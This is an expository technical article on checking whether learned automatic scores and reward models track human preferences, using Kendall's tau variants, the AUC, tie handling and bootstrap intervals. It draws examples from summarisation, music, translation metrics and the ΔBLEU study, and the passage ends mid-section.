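# Kendall's tau and bootstrap confidence intervals as checks that an automatic score tracks human preference

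## Automatic scores learned from human preferences

An automatic score is a learned function that assigns a number to an output, such as a summary, a translation or a generated song. The number is meant to reflect human preference. Developers fit the function to choices people have already made, then use it in place of people because asking them about every new output is slow and expensive. Developers can check the score against human judgments not used to fit it with Kendall's tau, which measures rank correlation, and the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample.

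In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labellers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better. They released 64,832 of these judgments and trained a model that takes a post and one summary and returns a single score. They then used that score as the target for training a summariser, which produced summaries that no person had read. If the score had matched the labellers' preferences only on summaries they had already judged, the summariser would have been learning the wrong thing, and no one could have detected this from the score alone.

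Asking people to choose the better of two outputs has an advantage over asking them to mark each out of ten. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a score for machine-generated music, points out that rating scales drift between people and even between one person's sessions, whereas someone choosing between two clips needs only their own scale. Scores learned from human preferences are now used in music and image generation, in machine translation, in image captioning, and in chatbot training, where developers call them reward models. Some scores learn from ratings of single outputs instead, including several of the captioning metrics examined in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The same checks apply to these scores.

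### How choices become a score

Most scores that learn from choices rest on the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo documented it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as notable areas of application for such methods. The model gives every item a number s and turns the difference between two of those numbers into a probability:

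P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference s(A) − s(B) is the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A to B. The probability that a person prefers A is therefore 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when A leads by one point, 0.88 when it leads by two, and 0.95 when it leads by three.

Ranking a sports league requires one number per team, and the teams meet often. Reward models face a harder problem, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) explain in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, because a typical output in a preference data set appears in only one comparison. By contrast, a public chatbot ranking they describe used more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 systems, an average of over 26,000 per system. A single comparison is not enough to estimate a separate strength for each output,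 and a list of such strengths would not cover outputs outside the data set. The score therefore has to be a function of the output's content. Statisticians had taken the same step for sport by 1973, when they modelled a team's strength as a linear function of measured features. This reduces the problem to logistic regression on the difference between two teams' features. Reward models replace the linear function with a neural network.

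The network can be large or small. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already write summaries and added a randomly initialized linear layer that outputs the score. Kim and colleagues froze three pretrained encoders (two for audio, one for text) and trained only a small network of about 2.8 million parameters on top of them.

Training then adjusts the parameters to make the observed choices probable. For each comparison, the loss is

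loss = −ln sigmoid(s(preferred output) − s(rejected output)),

and the training procedure minimises its average over all the training comparisons. When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. When the preferred output leads by two points, the loss falls to 0.13, and when it trails by two points the loss is 2.13. The pull on the parameters follows the same pattern. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference has the size 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made, so a confident mistake moves the scores a lot and a confident success hardly at all. It never falls quite to zero, however. The model can always shave a little more off the loss by widening a gap that already points the right way, and Kim and colleagues note that the gaps can grow without bound.

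### Why only differences carry meaning

Adding 100 to every score does not change the difference between any two scores, because (s(A) + 100) − (s(B) + 100) = s(A) − s(B). The probabilities and the loss also stay the same, so no set of comparisons can show whether the right score for a summary is 3 or 103. If each comparison is between two outputs for the same input, the constant can even differ from one input to the next. For example, the loss does not change if every summary of one post gains five points and every summary of another loses two. A score of 4 for a summary of one post therefore does not show that it is better than a summary of another post with a score of 3.

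Developers usually pick the zero point of a reward model's scores by hand. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in the data averaged 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the same adjustment using answers written by labellers. These zero points are conventions, since a reward model is a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device", according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

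Unlike a shift, doubling every score makes all the predicted probabilities more extreme, though each comparison still points the same way. A nonlinear transformation can also change which comparison has the larger gap between its scores. For example, if one comparison has scores of 1 and 0 and another has scores of 3.5 and 3, the first has the larger gap, 1 against 0.5. Replacing each score s with e^s preserves the order within each comparison but changes the gaps to about 1.7 and 13, so the second is now larger. Sun and colleagues argue that this does not matter for picking the best output, because only the ranking of the outputs counts. It does matter to anyone who uses the size of a gap to judge how clear the human preference is.

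### Accuracy on seen and unseen comparisons

A comparison consists of two outputs, A and B, for the same input and a human judgment of which is better. The score difference is s(A) − s(B), which can be positive or negative. The margin is its absolute value, |s(A) − s(B)|, which is the same whichever output is labelled A. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the preferred output has the higher score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) count equal scores as half a success, so a score that gave every output the same number would have an accuracy of 0.5.

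A held-out set consists of comparisons that developers keep out of training. Kim and colleagues, for example, divided their data into 17,554 comparisons for training, 2,111 for deciding when to stop training, and 2,135 for the final test. The last two groups need to be separate because using comparisons to choose the stopping point slightly fits the score to them.

High accuracy on the training comparisons shows only that the model had enough capacity to reproduce them. It may have learned the particular texts rather than what people like. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers as the preferred outputs and four disagreeing answers as the rejected ones, then trained two kinds of score with the same data, loss and initial language models. One kind computes the score from the model's internal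 representation of the answer, using an added linear layer. The other uses the probability that the model gives to the answer's words, relative to the probability it gave them before training. Both reached an accuracy of 1 on the training comparisons. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the score with the added layer kept an accuracy of 1, while the other fell to about 0.02, so it ranked nearly every reworded comparison backwards.

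In that experiment, the score that failed on reworded answers had reached an accuracy of 1 on new inputs when the answers were the original eight. A developer who held out only inputs would have seen a perfect result. A report of held-out accuracy therefore has to state what the held-out comparisons share with the training data, whether inputs, outputs, judges or the systems that produced the outputs.

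Reward models also memorise readily in ordinary use. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two large collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 65% after one pass over the data to 63% after three for one collection, and from 72% to 69% for the other, although the training loss dropped sharply with each new pass. *Command A* (2025), which describes the language model of that name, reports that performance collapsed on a second pass and that the developers arranged their training to avoid one. A model can overfit even within one pass when comparisons overlap. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each input, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons that reuse the same few texts. When all the comparisons were shuffled together, the model overfitted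 before completing one pass. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the developers fixed this by processing all the comparisons for each input as a single unit.

Memorisation can affect the margins as easily as the accuracy. For one of their collections, Verhoeven and colleagues had users' ratings of each answer from 1 to 100, so they knew how strongly a user had preferred one answer to another. On comparisons the model had trained on, it gave the user's choice a markedly higher probability when the preference was stronger. On held-out comparisons, the strength of the preference made little difference except at the extremes. Someone who examined only the training data would have concluded that the score could tell strong preferences from weak ones.

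### Two questions about a held-out set

Accuracy only measures whether a score gets each comparison right or wrong, so two scores with the same accuracy can still behave quite differently. In the following invented example, ten people judged each of five comparisons.

| Comparison | People preferring A, out of 10 | Score difference, first score | Score difference, second score |
|---|---|---|---|
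| 1 | 10 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 9 | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | +0.3 | +2.2 |
| 5 | 4 | +0.2 | +1.8 |

Both scores match the majority preference in the first four comparisons but not in the fifth, so each has an accuracy of 0.8. The first score has wide margins where people agreed and narrow ones where they were nearly split. The second score has the opposite pattern, so a developer who trusted only its wide-margin comparisons would keep the least trustworthy ones.

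The Bradley–Terry formula implies that the size of a score difference carries information about human preference. This is plausible if people find it harder to choose between two outputs of similar quality, as Sun and colleagues explicitly assume. But people's preferences may not fit the formula. If they prefer A to B two times in three, and B to C two times in three, the formula requires them to prefer A to C four times in five. If they actually prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out exactly which preference data the model can represent. They also prove that, for other data, minimising the loss leads to the nearest Bradley–Terry approximation, with most weight on the comparisons that occur most often. How good that approximation is, and whether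 a network trained on a finite sample gets near it, must be tested on data. Accuracy is a poor test of whether score differences are informative. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping a tenth of the training labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point but noticeably shrank the score differences. Kendall's tau is a more direct test because it counts how often larger score differences go with clearer or more reliable preferences.

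The measured accuracy is also uncertain because it depends on which comparisons are in the test set. As Zhang and colleagues put it for captioned images, a test set is one draw from all those that someone could have collected, and another draw would have given a different accuracy. This uncertainty is much larger for small sets. Of the 2,035 comparisons without ties in Kim and colleagues' test set, only 20 came from a public site where listeners vote on pieces of music. If one listener changed their mind, the accuracy would move by five percentage points on those 20, but by only about 0.05 on the whole set. The bootstrap puts a range around the accuracy by repeatedly drawing from the test comparisons with replacement and recomputing the accuracy for each draw.

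Tau and the bootstrap interval describe only the population from which the test comparisons came. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy for a particular set of inputs and a particular distribution of outputs. It warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when developers use the score to train a language model, because the score is then applied to that model's own outputs on the training run's inputs. Stiennon and colleagues drew their posts from selected Reddit forums and kept only those whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or fragments of words) long. A confidence interval for accuracy on comparisons like these accounts for chance in which posts were sampled. It does not cover news articles, longer summaries, or a summariser that has since learned to write in a new way.

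## Kendall's tau between score differences and preferences

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same objects agree. Kendall (1938) proposed it in *A new measure of rank correlation*, although the idea of counting agreements and disagreements in order goes back at least to Fechner in 1897.

Suppose each observation has two values, x and y. Two observations form a concordant pair if the one with the larger x also has the larger y, and a discordant pair if the one with the larger x has the smaller y. Among n observations there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them are concordant, D are discordant and there are no ties, then

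tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

For example, a person ranks four summaries of an article from best to worst as K, L, M, N, and a score ranks them as K, M, L, N. Of the six pairs, only L and M are in opposite orders, so C is 5, D is 1 and tau is 4/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and, on average, 0 for unrelated rankings.

Tau is also the probability that a randomly drawn pair is concordant minus the probability that it is discordant. Newson (2002) explains this in *Parameters behind “nonparametric” statistics* with an example of two lecturers who mark the same exam scripts. If the tau between their marks is 0.7 and neither gives tied marks, they agree on which of two scripts is better 85% of the time and disagree 15% of the time. One lecturer can mark out of 20 and the other out of 100, because tau depends only on the order of the marks.

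*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* uses tau in this way for image captions. Each observation is a caption with its image, x is the metric's score and y is the human score. This works if scores for different images share a scale. Scores trained only on comparisons may not, because their zero point can differ from one input to the next. Two methods avoid this problem, and both are called Kendall's tau, but they measure different things.

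### Tau over outputs

One solution is to keep outputs as the observations but use only the pairs that people compared, which are always for the same input. Each comparison then counts once. It is concordant if the score favours the output that people preferred and discordant if it favours the other. Without ties, the concordant share is the accuracy p and the discordant share is 1 − p, so

tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

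An accuracy of 0.75 becomes a tau of 0.5, and an accuracy of 0.5 becomes a tau of 0. This tau is accuracy on a different scale, so it ranks any set of scores in the same order as accuracy does, and reporting both adds no information.

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) derives this equation for rankings of machine translation systems. Each observation is a whole system, and each comparison checks whether a metric and human judges agree on which of two systems is better. The organisers of an annual competition for translation metrics included Kendall's tau in their 2020 analysis and adopted "pairwise accuracy" in 2021. The paper that introduced pairwise accuracy did not mention that it was a rescaled tau.

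Thompson and colleagues also show how much information this calculation discards. The 2022 competition's English–German data had 14 translation systems, which form 91 pairs. The accuracies of the 21 metrics ranged from 0.626 to 0.813 but took only 11 distinct values, and five metrics tied exactly. A metric received the same credit for ranking a pair correctly whether it separated the two systems clearly or barely. When the researchers replaced each win or loss with a measure of its statistical confidence, for both the metric and the human judges, all 21 metrics had different values. Across six data sets, the number of statistically significant differences between metrics rose by 31% on average.

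### Tau over comparisons

The other solution treats each comparison as one observation. Now x is the signed score difference, s(A) − s(B), and y is the strength of the human preference for A. A pair consists of two comparisons, usually for two different inputs. The pair is concordant if people preferred A more strongly in the comparison with the larger score difference.

Kendall's tau orders the differences with their signs, so −2 ranks below −1, just as a strong preference for B ranks below a mild one on a scale from preferring B to preferring A. A score therefore does well if its differences rise from strongly negative, where people clearly preferred B, through zero to strongly positive, where they clearly preferred A.

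Taking differences cancels any constant added to all of one input's scores, so the zero point can vary between inputs without affecting tau. Doubling every score leaves this tau unchanged, but replacing each score s with e^s can change it. Two automatic scores can therefore rank the outputs for every input the same way, and so have the same accuracy, but have different values of tau over comparisons.

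### Yes/no preferences and the AUC

Most preference data sets record only which output won. In that case y is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. Let n1 be the number of comparisons that A won and n0 the number that B won. Two comparisons with the same winner are tied on y, so they count as neither concordant nor discordant. That leaves n1 × n0 pairs, each with one win for A and one for B. Such a pair is concordant if the score difference is larger in the comparison that A won.

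This leads to the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is a standard measure of how well a number separates two classes. Here it is the probability that a randomly drawn win for A has a larger score difference than a randomly drawn win for B, with equal differences counting as half. If E is the number of pairs with equal score differences, then C + D + E = n1 × n0, and

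AUC = (C + E/2) / (n1 × n0).

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2 AUC − 1 = (2C + E − C − D − E) / (n1 × n0) = (C − D) / (n1 × n0),

and therefore

C − D = n1 × n0 × (2 AUC − 1).

With yes/no preferences, the numerator of tau is the AUC in another form. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) places tau and the AUC under one measure, the C index, which is the share of pairs with different outcomes that the predictor puts in the right order, counting ties in the predictor as half. The C index equals the AUC for a yes/no outcome, and (tau + 1)/2 when neither variable has ties.

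The factor n1 × n0 affects tau but not the AUC. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) gives the relationship for a large population. If A wins half the comparisons, tau is AUC − 0.5, so a perfect score has a tau of only 0.5. If A wins 90% of them, tau is 0.36 × (AUC − 0.5), and a perfect score has a tau of only 0.18. Tau-b and tau-c, variants of tau, divide C − D by a different denominator to allow for ties between comparisons with the same winner.

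### Which output is called A

The AUC is defined only if each side wins at least one comparison. If a data set always lists the winner first, every comparison is a win for A, n0 is 0, and all pairs of comparisons are tied on preference. C and D are then both 0, so the AUC and tau-b are 0 divided by 0. The original tau's denominator counts all pairs, tied or not, so tau is 0 for every score. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that the AUC is not properly defined when all the outcomes are the same, and sets it to 1/2 for convenience. A program that follows this convention will report 1/2 for every score, which could be mistaken for evidence that the score is useless.

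This mistake is easy to make because the usual training loss takes the preferred output first and the rejected output second. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, puts all its comparisons in this order before training. Anyone who computes tau from a file prepared for training has to undo this ordering.

Swapping the two outputs' labels at random, with a coin toss for each comparison, solves the problem. A swap changes the sign of the score difference and turns a win for A into a win for B. About half the comparisons are then wins for A, and the label is unrelated to anything about the outputs.

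Random labels also prevent tau and the AUC from missing a constant bias towards one system. Suppose A is always the output of a new system and B the output of an old one. In four comparisons the score differences are +1, +2, +3 and +4. People preferred the old system's output in the first two comparisons and the new system's in the last two. Both wins for A have larger differences than both wins for B, so the AUC is 1. Yet the score favoured the new system every time, so its accuracy is only 0.5. Tau and the AUC miss the bias because they depend only on the order of the differences, which stays the same when a constant is added to all of them. Kim and colleagues warn that a score trained on existing music generators may have this kind of bias, placing a new generator's music uniformly too high or too low.

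A coin toss introduces chance variation, so two analysts can get slightly different values of tau from the same data. Entering every comparison twice, once in each order, avoids this. If A won a comparison with a score difference of +0.3, the data also include a comparison with a difference of −0.3 that B won. In the example of the two systems, entering both orders lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.75. The mirrored entries add no new evidence, so any calculation of uncertainty must still treat the sample as n comparisons, not 2n.

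### What tau adds to accuracy

When the sides are assigned at random, we can derive how the AUC depends on accuracy. Let p be the accuracy, and assume that no score difference is exactly zero. A comparison is correct if the score favoured the preferred output, and wrong otherwise. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn correct comparison has a larger margin than a randomly drawn wrong one, counting equal margins as half.

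If we draw one comparison that A won and one that B won, the score matches the human preference in each with probability p, because the sides are assigned at random.

- The score is right about both with probability p². The difference is positive where A won and negative where B won, so the pair is concordant whatever the margins.
- It is wrong about both with probability (1 − p)². The signs are reversed and the pair is discordant, again whatever the margins.
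- It is right about one and wrong about the other with probability 2p(1 − p). Both differences then have the same sign, and the order depends on their size. If both are positive, the score is right about A's win, and the pair is concordant if that comparison has the larger margin. If both are negative, the score is right about B's win, and the pair is concordant if B's win has the more negative difference, which again means the larger margin. In either case the probability of concordance is q.

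Adding up the concordant cases gives

AUC = p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

This holds on average over a large population when sides are assigned randomly, and exactly for the sample when every comparison appears in both orders.

When q is 0.5, margins are no guide to whether the score is right, and the formula reduces to p² + p(1 − p), which is p. The AUC then equals the accuracy. More generally, rearranging the formula gives

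AUC = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1),

2 AUC − 1 = (2p − 1) + 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

The term 2p − 1 is tau over outputs, which depends only on accuracy. The other term contains everything that tau over comparisons adds for yes/no preferences, and it depends only on p and q.

The following eight comparisons show how large the addition can be. A won four of them and B won four.

| | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|
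| Score differences where A won | −0.1, +0.3, +0.5, +0.7 | −0.7, +0.1, +0.3, +0.5 |
| Score differences where B won | +0.2, −0.4, −0.6, −0.8 | +0.8, −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| q | 1 | 0 |
| Concordant and discordant pairs | 15 and 1 | 9 and 7 |
| AUC | 15/16 | 9/16 |
| Tau-b | 0.66 | 0.09 |

Both scores get six comparisons right and two wrong. Score X's two errors have margins of 0.1 and 0.2, smaller than any of its correct margins, and together they form its only discordant pair. Score Y's errors have margins of 0.7 and 0.8, larger than any of its correct margins, and it has seven discordant pairs. Four of them involve its difference of −0.7, in a comparison that A won, which is lower than the differences in all four comparisons that B won. The other three pair its difference of +0.8, in a comparison that B won, with the lower differences in the other three comparisons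 that A won. Tau-b divides C − D by the square root of 16 × 28, where 16 is the number of pairs with different winners and 28 is the number of all pairs. That gives 14/21.2 for X and 2/21.2 for Y.

X and Y are the extreme cases for an accuracy of 75%. The AUC ranges from p², when q is 0, to 1 − (1 − p)², when q is 1. Kim and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.7086 on their held-out comparisons, which alone is compatible with any AUC from 0.50 to 0.92. They also found that accuracy rose with the margin, so q for their score is above 0.5.

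The AUC depends less on q as accuracy rises. It differs from accuracy by at most p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.5 but only 0.09 at 0.9. Even at an accuracy of 0.75, margins don't matter in 62.5% of the pairs, because the score is right about both comparisons or wrong about both.

A score can therefore have a higher tau than another even if its margins are less informative. Suppose one score has an accuracy of 0.8 and a q of 0.5, so its margins give no information about when it is wrong. Another has an accuracy of 0.7 and a q of 0.7. The first has an AUC of 0.80 and the second 0.784, so the first has the higher tau. To measure how informative the margins are, it is better to compute q directly and report it next to accuracy.

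Other fields use the same quantity under different names. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it to test whether a language model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) does so for models that make decisions. Psychologists call it the area under the type 2 ROC curve. In *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, participants chose the location of a target letter and rated their confidence, and the researchers calculated how well the confidence separated correct choices from incorrect ones. All of these measures depend only on order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score with a two-point margin should be right 88% of the time, but a score can have a q of 1 even if its accuracy at that margin is far from 88%.

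### Graded preferences

With yes/no preferences, tau can only measure whether larger score differences go with correct verdicts. The data do not record preference strength, so testing whether larger differences go with stronger preferences requires y to take more than two values.

The preference y can be graded in several ways. If ten people judge each comparison, y can be the share who preferred A. If annotators say whether one output is "slightly" or "much" better, y can take four ordered grades: "B much better", "B slightly better", "A slightly better" and "A much better". These grades need no numerical values, since tau uses only their order.

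Recording how much better the preferred output is, rather than only which side won, makes many tied pairs usable. Suppose there are 100 comparisons, with 25 in each of four grades (A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B much better). Recording only the winner would leave 2,500 usable pairs, each with one win for A and one for B. The grades add another 1,250, in which the same side won both comparisons but by different amounts. To agree with the grades on these added pairs, the score difference must be larger for a much better output than for a slightly better one.

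The invented example in the previous section had ten judges for each of five comparisons and two scores, each with an accuracy of 0.8. For the first score, the order of the differences matches the order of the vote shares, so tau is 1. For the second score, five of the ten pairs are concordant and five are discordant, so tau is 0.

The first score reached a tau of 1 even though it favored A by 0.2 in a comparison where only four of the ten people preferred A. This error did not lower tau because the difference was still in the right place in the order, below the +0.3 for the comparison where six people preferred A. Entering each comparison in both orders reveals the error. The comparison and its mirror image, which has a difference of −0.2 and six votes out of ten, then form a discordant pair, the only one among 43 untied pairs.

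Listing the winner first is even more misleading with graded preferences than with yes/no ones, because tau is no longer undefined and the result looks normal. Suppose 6, 8 and 10 out of ten people preferred A in three comparisons, and the score differences are −3, −2 and −1. The score is higher for the wrong output every time, but tau is 1. Kaufmann and colleagues train their models on comparisons ranked by strength, with the winner first. To avoid this problem, they add an artificial item with a fixed difference of 0 at the bottom of every ranking, so the model has to give every real comparison a positive difference as well as put them in the right order.

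Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a measure that deliberately ignores direction. Their Pearson distance correlation is the linear correlation between the absolute sizes of the true differences in quality and those of the predicted differences. Reversing the sign of every predicted difference leaves it unchanged, so it isolates strength, whereas tau over comparisons mixes strength with direction. Tau needs only the human grades, but the Pearson distance correlation requires the true differences, which real data sets do not contain. As a substitute, the researchers suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on all the data and treating its differences as the true ones when testing models trained on less data.

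The grades may be poor measures of strength, and people may use words like "slightly" and "much" differently. Kaufmann and colleagues examined this with MultiPref, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, each judged by four of 227 crowdworkers who also said whether their preference was slight or clear. Ranking comparisons by how far the four annotators agreed improved a reward model's result on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Ranking them by how strong the annotators said their preferences were improved it by only 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance, even though the researchers ranked each annotator's judgments separately. They attribute this partly to noise in the stated strengths and partly to an imbalance between the two labels, which limited the number of usable rankings. Response times did not help in this data set, perhaps because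 annotators had other questions to answer as well.

This experiment concerned training, not testing, but it suggests that vote shares are the better choice for y when several people have judged each comparison. When only one person has judged each comparison, restricting the pairs to comparisons by the same annotator at least ensures that "slightly" and "much" come from one person's scale.

### The ΔBLEU study

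An early example of correlating differences with differences comes from *ΔBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a metric for automatically generated replies to Twitter messages, where many different replies can be good. The established metric, BLEU, counts the short word sequences an output shares with reference texts. To collect more references, the researchers searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for similar ones, then had five crowdworkers rate each retrieved reply. ΔBLEU weights each match by these ratings, on a scale from −1 to +1, so sharing words with a bad reply can lower the score. ΔBLEU was not trained on comparisons, but like a reward model, it uses human judgments of some texts to score others.

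To test it, the researchers had seven systems reply to 2,114 messages. They chose 12 pairs of systems, and five crowdworkers saw each pair's replies in random order and rated each reply's relevance to the conversation on a five-point scale. This produced about 126,000 judgments.

The observations in the correlation were groups of 100 messages, all answered by the same two systems. For each group, x was the difference between the two systems' metric scores and y was the difference between their average human ratings. This gave about 250 observations with finely graded preferences. A pair of groups was concordant if the group with the larger difference in metric score also had the larger difference in human rating. Because the result depends on how the messages are grouped, the researchers repeated the grouping 1,000 times and averaged the correlations.

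With all the references, ΔBLEU had a tau of 0.342 (95% confidence interval 0.265 to 0.415). The best version of BLEU, which used only the highly rated references, had a tau of 0.232 (0.150 to 0.312). Leaving ties aside, this means ΔBLEU put about 67% of the pairs in the right order and BLEU about 62%. The intervals overlap, as Galley and colleagues acknowledge. The same seven systems also recur throughout, so the 250 observations carry less information than 250 independent ones would.

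Adding the poorly rated references lowered BLEU's tau from 0.232 to 0.212, because BLEU scores a match with a bad reply as highly as a match with a good one. The same references raised ΔBLEU's tau from 0.281 to 0.342, which also supports the idea behind the metric.

Galley and colleagues chose groups of 100 because correlations with human ratings tend to be higher for larger groups, but groups of more than 100 would have left too few observations for a conclusive result. Group size can have a large effect. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, notes that for translation into English, BLEU's linear correlation with human ratings is above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single sentences. One possible reason is that a metric may separate bad outputs from the rest but not average ones from good ones. ΔBLEU's tau of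 0.342 is therefore evidence about comparing two systems over 100 replies, and the tau for choosing the better of two individual replies could be much lower.

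## How ties and the choice of test items change tau

Two observations are tied if they have the same score or the same human preference. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so any formula for tau needs a rule for it. Let T_x be the number of pairs tied only on the score, T_y the number tied only on the human preference, and T_xy the number tied on both. The number of all pairs is then

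N = C + D + T_x + T_y + T_xy = n(n − 1)/2.

### Tau-a, tau-b and tau-c

The three standard variants have the same numerator, C − D, apart from a constant factor:

tau-a = (C − D) / N

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y))

tau-c = 2(C − D) / (n²(m − 1)/m)

In tau-c, m is the number of distinct values in whichever variable has fewer of them.

Each tie lowers the highest value that tau-a, Kendall's original formula, can reach. Tau-b divides C − D by the geometric mean of the number of pairs that people did not tie and the number that the score did not tie. It can therefore reach 1 only if the score has ties exactly where the human preferences do. Tau-c divides by the largest C − D possible when the observations are spread evenly over m values, so a score without ties can reach 1.

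These rules matter a great deal for yes/no preferences. Suppose a score perfectly separates the wins for A from the wins for B, and each side wins half of a large number of comparisons. Tau-a is then only 0.5, tau-b is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71, and tau-c, with m equal to 2, is 1.

The maxima also depend on how often each side won:

| Share of comparisons won by A | Highest tau-a | Highest tau-b | Highest tau-c |
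|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

These figures assume many comparisons and no ties in the score. Dividing any of the three taus by its maximum then gives 2 AUC − 1. If each side wins half the comparisons, a reported tau of 0.35 means an AUC of 0.85 if it is tau-a, 0.75 if it is tau-b and 0.68 if it is tau-c. With four equally common grades, the three maxima are 0.75, 0.87 and 1. Readers need to know the variant and its attainable maximum to interpret a reported tau.

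With yes/no preferences, discarding the margins can raise tau-b. Suppose a score has an accuracy of 0.75, and a correct comparison has a larger margin than an incorrect one 70% of the time. The score's AUC is 0.825, its tau-b is 0.46 and its tau-c is 0.65. Replacing every score difference with +1 or −1, according to its sign, raises tau-b to 0.50, because the score now has ties where the preferences do. Tau-c falls to 0.50, as it should when information is lost. Tau-b is therefore a poor choice for comparing a score that has many ties with one that has few.

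### Ties in the translation competitions

The organisers of the annual competition for translation metrics at WMT, a machine translation conference, have changed their rule for ties several times. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, list the formulas used for individual translations up to 2022:

| Years | Formula | Effect of a tie in the metric alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (C − D − T_x) / (C + D + T_x) | Counts as a discordant pair |
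| 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) | None |
| 2014–2016 | (C − D) / (C + D + T_x) | Pulls the result towards 0 |
| 2021–2022 | tau-b | Pulls the result towards 0, but less strongly |

Before 2021, all the formulas left out pairs that people had tied. The organisers did not want to penalise a metric for giving slightly different scores to two translations that people considered equal. In some years they used only pairs with a large difference in human ratings.

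These choices began to matter more in 2020, when the competition replaced crowdworkers' ratings with scores based on errors marked by expert translators. Two translations often have the same error score. In the 2022 English–German data, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same text had tied human scores, and in three quarters of those ties neither translation contained an error. A formula that omits tied pairs cannot show whether a metric gives equally good translations the same score.

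Language models used as metrics can produce many ties. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, prompted GPT-4 to rate translations from 0 to 100. It gave 53% of them a score of 95 when it had a human reference translation, and 61% when it did not. In the English–German data, this metric tied 70% of the pairs, while two leading metrics trained to predict human scores tied about 1%.

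Deutsch and colleagues found that the GPT-4 metric ranked first of 18 under tau-b, with 0.322, but 15th under the formula used from 2017 to 2020, with −0.367. Under the older formula, a metric that gives every translation the same score has a tau of −1, the same as one that ranks every pair backwards. Breaking ties at random raised the tau of a GPT-3.5 version of the metric from −0.344 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information about quality.

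### An example with 15 pairs

Deutsch and colleagues use six translations to show that none of the existing variants of tau deals well with ties. Human raters gave the translations error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric, here called V, gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1. Another, W, gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Six translations form 15 pairs, and people rated six of those pairs as ties. Of the two automatic scores, V reproduces all six ties and orders eight of the other nine pairs correctly. W orders all nine correctly but breaks all six ties.

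| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that match the human result, out of 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Tau-c | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| All three formulas of 2010–2020 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy that credits correct ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The metrics have nearly the same tau-b, but W does better on every other version of tau and gets a perfect score with the 2010–2020 formulas. The tau-c values here are twice those Deutsch and colleagues report, because their formula omits the usual factor of 2.

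Whether V is really better depends on what the human ties mean. If the four translations are equally good, W's scores show differences that do not exist. If the raters used a coarse scale and missed small differences, W might be detecting real ones. Deutsch and colleagues argue that ties between expert error scores are more trustworthy than ties between crowdworkers' ratings. The same question arises for preference data with a "no preference" option, which an annotator may choose because the outputs are equally good or because the choice is hard.

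### How rounding can raise a correlation

Tau-b is undefined when all the values of one variable are equal. This is common when tau-b is computed separately for each source text, because each text has only about 15 translations. Evaluators drop the undefined results and average the rest.

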